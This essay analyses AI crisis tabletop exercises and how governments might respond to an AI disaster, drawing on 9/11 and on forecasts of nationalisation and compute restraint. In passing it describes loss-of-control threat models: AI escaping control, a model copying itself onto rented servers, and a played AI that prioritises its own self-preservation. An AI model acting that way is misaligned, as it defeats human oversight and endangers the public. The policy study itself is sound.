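The largest set of exercises concerned a danger that security officials already know. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

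Familiarity didn't lead the players to agree. They argued about whether AI fundamentally changes the biological threat or only makes existing attackers more effective, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. They also disagreed about what should justify escalation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. The capability they wanted most was better biological surveillance, to detect an outbreak early.

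ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), a summary of the same report, puts the result more strongly. It says the exercises showed that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible, and that players consistently preferred resilience, such as more medical countermeasures and better threat detection. RAND's own summary presents restricting models as an open dispute, so the players may have been less pessimistic than ThinkTankWeekly's summary suggests.

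If they did prefer resilience, they had a good reason. Restricting one country's models has a low r unless other countries join in, whereas vaccines and surveillance protect a population regardless of who made the virus or which model they used. These measures also offend no AI company and concede nothing to China, which keeps C low. An official can therefore take the danger very seriously and still choose a policy that doesn't restrict AI development.

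### When an incident becomes a crisis

The American exercises began with an event that was clearly not routine. A European series began with a more ambiguous one, and all its players were senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty officials playing cabinet members. RAND's European branch developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The three sessions had at least 45 officials in total, compared with 17 in Robot Insurgency.

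In this misuse scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that would no longer solve the problem.

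Players in all three countries argued about when a growing number of attacks stops being an operational problem and becomes a national crisis. They debated what they were facing instead of responding to it, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. Robot Insurgency seems to have produced no such argument, presumably because 26 people had died in one city. The European scenario was more like COVID-19 or a worsening statistic than Birkland's sudden focusing event, and so is most of the evidence about AI so far. American officials ignored JadePuffer, the ransomware operation that ran on AI from start to finish. A threshold set beforehand might at least have obliged someone to look at it.

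FlowGPT's connection to the state made it politically harder for the cabinet to act against the company. The cabinet would have had to admit that it had governed the technology badly and damage a strategic asset it had paid for. France had faced a milder version of this choice in 2023, over Mistral and the EU's AI Act. The players also could not independently assess FlowGPT's risks, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment, even though the developer had a strong incentive to reassure them. They thought governments could use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information.

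Players also disagreed about whom to tell about the attacks. Some intelligence might be safe only with a few trusted allies, but sharing it widely, even with potential adversaries, could stop more attacks. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis. Players found it more useful to give the people most at risk specific advice than to issue a general public warning or say nothing.

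The European officials also saw the simulated crisis as an opportunity, because it brought attention, money and political will that they could use for lasting preparations. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. But everyone in the exercise had agreed to set aside the afternoon for AI, and they had no budget dispute or election to distract them.

### How far to trust the results

The biggest limitation is that participants don't have to work out for themselves whether an AI has escaped. In Robot Insurgency, an expert announces it, whereas a real warning can stall at many points before officials reach that conclusion. The exercise can therefore suggest what officials would do if they believed in a loss of control, but it provides almost no evidence about what would convince them.

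The simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) involved more uncertainty. Participants at a Washington symposium received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have achieved AGI. Teams playing the CIA, the State Department, China and others struggled with how to check the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every possibility. The organisers published no account of what the teams decided, so the event shows that participants felt unprepared but not how they would have acted.

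Players also face no real consequences for their advice. In Robot Insurgency they asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect society, but those measures couldn't lower a real share price or put anyone out of work. The exercise also ends when the committee makes its recommendation, so it omits the president's decision. That is the stage at which the real order on AI testing failed in May 2026, when Trump overrode his own senior officials.

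RAND's choice of players probably makes officials look readier to take the danger seriously than they are. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added others whose agencies AGI might affect, people whom invitees recommended, and policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. Like the IST survey, this selection leaves out most officials who have never thought about the subject. Analysts also made up 33 of the 50 players of Robot Insurgency, so it's hard to know whose opinions the report reflects. The analysts may have persuaded the officials, or the reverse. Several donors who helped pay for the work, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, are prominent funders of efforts to reduce AI risk, though RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

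These problems affect some findings more than others. An exercise is a poor guide to whether a president would shut down part of the power grid, but it is much better at revealing that nobody in the room knows whether the government could do so, because that gap doesn't depend on what the players believe or have at stake. The need for fast attribution is also a fairly robust finding, since it came up in every run of Robot Insurgency, follows from the logic of the choice, and has a parallel in war games about ordinary cyberattacks. The predictions about cooperation with China deserve the least trust. Trump publicly rejected working with China on AI safety even after the real incidents of 2026, though nobody had died in those.

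### Whether playing changes minds

Advocates might care more about whether an exercise changes players' beliefs than about what the players choose. Officials spend two hours thinking closely about the danger, far longer than in most briefings, and they have to argue about it instead of listening. Exercises might achieve what Segerie hopes repeated conversations will, or they might affect policy as little as *The Day After* affected Reagan's.

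Nobody seems to have published a study of whether taking part in a simulated AI crisis changed officials' later views. RAND's facilitators ask players to reconsider their first-turn decisions, but that measures how they react to a new development in the scenario. Smith and colleagues don't report how likely players considered a loss of control before and after the game, or whether any of them did anything differently at work afterwards.

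Such a study wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could ask officials for their probability estimates before the exercise, just afterwards and again six months later. They could invite twice as many people as they need, choose at random who plays first, and ask those still waiting the same questions. With 52 runs in a year, RAND could have collected several hundred answers, although busy officials might not reply to the last questionnaire.

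*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is an anecdotal account by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, of playing an AI in another group's game. A dice roll made his character not evil, but more concerned with preserving itself than with doing right by humanity. He found it interesting to see the world from the position of a system that had to succeed with those values. Adler already thought that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so his account is evidence that a game can add something for a person who is already worried, which is much easier than persuading a sceptical minister.

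AI companies have begun rehearsing too. Curi reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the executives see no chance of passing regulation now but want to influence the laws politicians turn to after such an event.

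## What governments might do after a severe AI disaster

The companies rehearsing for a catastrophic AI event expect politicians to turn afterwards to whatever laws are readily available. The American response to 11 September 2001, when al Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, is a good test of this expectation. An official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, later interviewed the president and his advisers and read their memos. Its report shows what they believed before the attacks and which plans they used afterwards.

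### The warnings of 2001

The CIA put more than 40 articles relating to Osama bin Laden into President George W. Bush's daily brief between 20 January and 10 September 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*. In late June, analysts warned of "spectacular" attacks with many casualties. By late July, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, felt that the situation could not "get any worse", and two counterterrorism officials considered resigning so they could go public. On 6 August the brief included an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", the first that year about an attack in the United States. Bush told the Commission that he had taken the article to be historical, and was heartened that the FBI had 70 investigations under way. The National Security Council did not meet to discuss the article.

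Officials had some reason to discount the warnings before the September 11 attacks. Few reports gave a time, place or method, and most of those that did concerned targets overseas. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, questioned the reporting, and some wondered whether bin Laden was only trying to study American reactions. Counterterrorism officials had expected an attack on 4 July, but none came, and by the end of the month the surge of threats had stopped.

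Before September 11, 2001, US officials also underestimated how bad a terrorist attack could be. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans by then. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that some officials in effect treated the group as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every couple of years. Others saw it as the spearhead of a much larger movement. Nobody made the two sides debate this, and the intelligence agencies had not produced a national estimate of the terrorist threat since 1997. When Clarke asked his superiors to imagine the day after an attack, even he wrote of hundreds of dead.

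In the decision rule, p was high by July but L was too low, perhaps by a factor of ten. Respondents to the IST survey similarly thought AI was much more likely to escape human control than to kill millions of people. They may be right. But if a briefing persuades officials only that an AI failure is likely, they may still think of it as a nuisance.

### What was ready on 12 September

On the afternoon of the September 11 attacks, Bush opened a video conference by telling his advisers that the country was at war, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime*. The next six weeks show that a frightened government can move fast and that it relies heavily on what it already has.

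| Days after the attacks | What the government did | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials resumed work on a presidential directive against al Qaeda | A draft from that summer |
| 2 | The Senate passed an anti-terrorism measure | A budget bill to attach it to |
| 9 | Bush announced a homeland security adviser | No agency with security at home as its main job |
| 26 | American forces began air strikes in Afghanistan | Strike options, but no plan that the commander thought could eliminate al Qaeda there |
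| 31 | The attorney general encouraged agencies to refuse freedom-of-information requests | A policy planned well before the attacks |
| 45 | Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers | No finished bill; an early version took shape within a week |

Wong (2005), in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, recounts that the Senate debated its version of the Patriot Act for about half an hour and that only one senator spoke against it. He argues that Congress never seriously examined whether the act was necessary or would work. But the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act* traces the law to a Justice Department draft that legislators substantially modified and added to. So in 2001 the government did not need a finished bill to legislate, but the department that wrote the first draft had a large influence on the result.

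Governments may respond to a disaster with measures they had already planned, even if those measures have little to do with it. The Lawyers Committee for Human Rights found that officials had planned the restriction on freedom-of-information requests before the attack. After an AI disaster, governments could similarly adopt existing proposals on surveillance, immigration or trade with China.

### How the response reached Iraq

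On the afternoon of 11 September, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that his instinct was to hit Saddam Hussein at the same time as bin Laden, according to notes the Commission obtained. Wolfowitz pressed the case for days. On 17 September he wrote that if there was even a 10% chance that Saddam was behind the attacks, the government should give maximum priority to eliminating that threat. He thought the odds were much higher. The next day Clarke's office reported that it had found no "compelling case" for Iraqi involvement.

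Bush chose Afghanistan first. He told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that Iraq was not the immediate problem, and he turned down a general's request for more planning against Iraq. But he told the Pentagon to be ready in case Iraq acted against American interests. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and the administration justified the war largely by Saddam's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission, which Bush appointed to investigate the intelligence, concluded that the pre-war assessments "were all wrong".

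Wolfowitz's argument has the same form as a common case for acting on catastrophic AI risk, which holds that a 10% chance of something terrible deserves a very strong response. Nothing is wrong with that form, but the decision rule also includes how much the response would reduce the risk (r) and what it would cost (C). Removing Saddam could do little about al Qaeda if he had no part in the attacks, and the war cost far more than its advocates expected. People who want governments to act on a fairly small chance of an AI catastrophe have to show that the proposed measure would reduce that chance.

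The domestic response also reached beyond its target. Immigration agents arrested 768 people while following up leads from the investigation. When the Commission asked what the arrests had achieved against terrorism, the Justice Department named six of the people arrested. It linked two of the six directly to a terrorist organisation, and one of the two had been in custody since before the attacks. The arrests may have deterred others, since a senior al Qaeda prisoner said that closer monitoring of immigrants had made it harder for the group to operate.

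Before September 11, the officials who wanted to remove Saddam Hussein were one faction among several. The attacks seemed to confirm their general outlook, that hostile states and unconventional weapons were an urgent danger and America should use its power against them, although the attacks did not confirm their view of Iraq. Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that George W. Bush had planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until September 11 reversed the plan, and they expect AI to disrupt strategies at least as much.

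An AI disaster could likewise strengthen a faction whose favourite policy does little about the cause. If an American company's AI agents shut down a power grid, people who already wanted to confront China might gain the most influence in the first week, before investigators traced the shutdown to the agents. After the September 11 attacks, by contrast, early signs pointed to al Qaeda within hours. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus might instead help people who mainly worry about AI systems escaping control.

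One weakness of the comparison is that Al Qaeda was a foreign enemy that the government could bomb, and hardly anyone in America would object to its destruction. After an AI disaster, the culprit might be one of the country's most valuable companies, whose models the army, the banks and the government itself were using.

### Taking control of the companies

Aschenbrenner thinks an alarmed government would take charge of AI development. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts a government AGI project in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government might act after an AI system helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems by itself, or after it discovers that Chinese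 spies have infiltrated the companies.

He argues that a company could not be left in charge because only the state could protect the models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He adds that an elected government has a tested chain of command, whereas a chief executive with superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the government. He also doesn't trust competing start-ups to decide whether to delay a training run for safety while a rival is catching up.

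Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy. His main precedents are the COVID-19 pandemic and the atomic bomb. In the pandemic, American officials went from dismissing the danger to shutting down the country within weeks. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding, which was only $6,000, and the full effort began in December 1941.

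Mythos and the Hugging Face breach were roughly the kind of demonstrations he described, and they frightened officials in 2026, about when he said the mood in Washington would darken. But the government mainly responded by asking companies for early access to their models and for promises to hire auditors. He may have been wrong that this alarm would lead to the project, although the date he gave for it has not arrived.

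A rival forecast, known as soft nationalisation, is that the government will gradually tighten its control through contracts, security rules and licences, without owning anything. The Manhattan Project built an industry almost from nothing, but AI already has more than a trillion dollars of private investment and tens of thousands of workers. Some leading laboratories are part of companies such as Google and Meta, whose other businesses depend on their models. Seizing them would sharply reduce share prices and probably slow the research the government wanted. Officials could get most of what they need from resident inspectors, seats on boards, approval of large training runs and limits on who may buy a model. In the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, the government replaced the heads of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

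The events of 2026, particularly the export controls in June, fit this forecast better. The two forecasts are also more alike than you would guess from their names, since Aschenbrenner says the project he forecasts might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. They differ mostly on speed and on whether the companies would keep competing.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 suggests why security agencies might want such control. When the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, it objected that Anthropic had kept a say in how the military could use its AI, through safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing, rather than that the AI was too dangerous.

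An agency that thinks this way could respond to a frightening new model by demanding fewer restrictions on how it uses the model. But the dispute is limited evidence. It was partly political, and it began before Mythos, so it was not a response to alarm about AI. The government also dropped the supplier, which is close to the opposite of taking it over, and was talking to Anthropic again less than two months later.

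### Speeding up or holding back

Governments might tighten their control of AI without slowing its development. Aschenbrenner wants a government AI project partly so that democracies can win a race against China, and those who predict soft nationalisation assume that the United States will not slow down without an agreement that includes its rivals. If officials blamed a disaster on a foreign state or on weak defences, they could easily conclude that the country needed better AI sooner, as many players in the RAND exercises did. Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare steps that reduce the risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness".

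Governments might hold back AI development if they came to see the technology itself as the danger, but they would probably start by restricting other people's AI. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping thousands of their own. The first subject on which Washington and Beijing found common ground in May 2026 was keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Such an agreement would reduce the risk of misuse, but the two countries racing hardest to improve the most capable models would still have them.

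Aschenbrenner's project could in principle lead to restraint as well. A single national effort with a comfortable lead could stop for three months to check a worrying test result, while several competing companies might be unable to. He admits he isn't confident the government would make such decisions competently.

### Whether the alarm would come too late

A government that chose restraint might no longer be able to enforce it. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky), explains how that could happen in *The Closing Window* (2026).

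Barnett starts from a plan to stop the development of more dangerous AI. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would defeat the limit, and let other countries verify these measures. People could keep using existing models. The plan depends on training being harder to hide than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

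Several trends weaken the plan. Most computing power for AI is still in fairly few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and smuggled chips leave no reliable records. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training it in the same time two years from now would take about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, which would still need a conspicuous building. At the fast rate it would take about 28 chips, which would fit in a small room.

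Training a dangerous model would damage the plan most, even if its developer never released it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, so inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run the model, instead of a few enormous ones that could train it.

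| How hard to undo | Changes that would make restraint harder |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need less training; a catastrophically dangerous model, trained or released; an AI that can survive and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; many more chip makers; training spread over small sites; research that continues despite a ban; society's dependence on AI; more countries with a leading role |
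| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violators |

September 11 suggests that political obstacles like those in the bottom row can vanish within days. A disaster would not affect the changes in the top row, and it might be a sign that one of them had already happened. A model able to kill thousands of people would probably meet Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous, and somebody would have a copy. This seriously weakens the case that a disaster would lead to restraint. The most useful warning would come from a model too weak to be a lasting danger, as in the Hugging Face breach, but governments have responded to such warnings with letters and voluntary promises.

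Barnett concedes that nobody can say where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty means nobody can say whether it is already too late, and officials who hear every year that time is about to run out may stop listening.

The window could also close more slowly than he fears. He notes that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, and that new ways of making them have historically taken decades to mature. A model that was dangerous only when it ran for a long time on many chips would still need a large data centre, which inspectors could find. His standard is also high, since he wants near certainty that no dangerous model gets through. He accepts that his measures matter less to a government satisfied with legal liability or company reports. A slowdown that let some dangerous models through might still be worth having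 if it gave researchers an extra year.

His proposals for keeping the option open may have larger downsides than he suggests. He wants chips that work only if they report their location, and fewer direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. These rules would give governments a lot of power over computing, and the arrests of 2001 show how widely a frightened government can use its powers. He also wants export controls to keep chip-making in a few countries, but these could spread it by pushing China to make its own chips.

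### What governments could prepare

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments start preparing from what they must be able to do, whereas the usual method is to rank risks by likelihood and harm and plan for those at the top. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented servers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the server company shut it down, even if they don't know how likely the scenario is. The same questions come up in many other scenarios, so the answers are useful even if this one never happens.

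One method assesses 65 response capabilities in 28 scenarios covering loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each pair, raters judge whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what harm using it might do. In a pilot, they rated 13 capabilities and judged that 12 would need advance preparation. The abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. A government could therefore choose a lead agency for each type of crisis before its officials agree on how likely those crises are. The ranking is tentative because the research team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each judgment.

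Badly chosen scenarios can also distort this kind of planning. Mengesha and colleagues note that the American government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the years after September 11, and that 12 of them involved terrorism. A list written after the first AI disaster could likewise focus too heavily on that kind of disaster.

Reporting rules would help officials hear about smaller failures before larger ones happen. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes rules modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, for example because it cannot help an amateur break into a power station. Anything that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even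 if it did no harm. The company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of finding out. The agency could help contain the problem, investigate the cause, and then require every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

This proposal would settle in advance what counts as an incident, which the channel between Washington and Beijing has not done. But it covers only models that the public can already use, so it would have missed the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI was testing its models internally. Ortega says a similar argument could cover internal use. The 24 hours also start only when the company notices the incident, and a company that made vague claims would have fewer incidents to report. RAND found that nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write procedures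 for raising the alarm and practise them regularly.

If a disaster happened in 2027, members of Congress could take up the three proposals from late 2026. None of them would set up the international inspections that Barnett thinks restraint requires.

### Does preparation steer a crisis?

The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from single cases. The closest thing to a comparison is the summer of 2001, when the US government had to respond to the same warnings at home and abroad. Agencies working overseas had a "playbook", as a White House official told the 9/11 Commission. They closed the embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and launched operations with some 20 countries against al Qaeda cells. Agencies at home had no such plan, and nobody told them to write one. An immigration official asked for a summary of the threat to send to field offices but never received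 it. The playbook probably made a difference, but some of the contrast would have arisen without it because the warnings were mainly about attacks overseas.

Governments can find a gap in their preparations and still fail to fill it. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. According to the Commission, Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to decide when the pilots could fire, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution. Military planners later considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because they thought it unrealistic.

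A government can also prepare carefully for the wrong event, as Britain did with its influenza plans, which failed against COVID-19. A government with no suitable plan can sometimes improvise one. In Afghanistan, the CIA and the US armed forces organized a campaign with local militias that drove the Taliban from Kabul within about five weeks of the first air strikes.

The directive against al Qaeda is probably the best guide to how a government might use a policy drafted before a disaster. Officials had worked on it all summer and took it up again on the evening of the September 11 attacks. Bush signed the final version on 25 October. By then he had decided on a global war against terrorism, and the original draft had in effect become the first annex to a broader directive. Having the draft ready saved time and helped make al Qaeda the first target, but it did not limit the war to al Qaeda.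 A draft law on frontier AI might similarly be adopted with its testing rules intact, but as part of a much larger programme to beat China.
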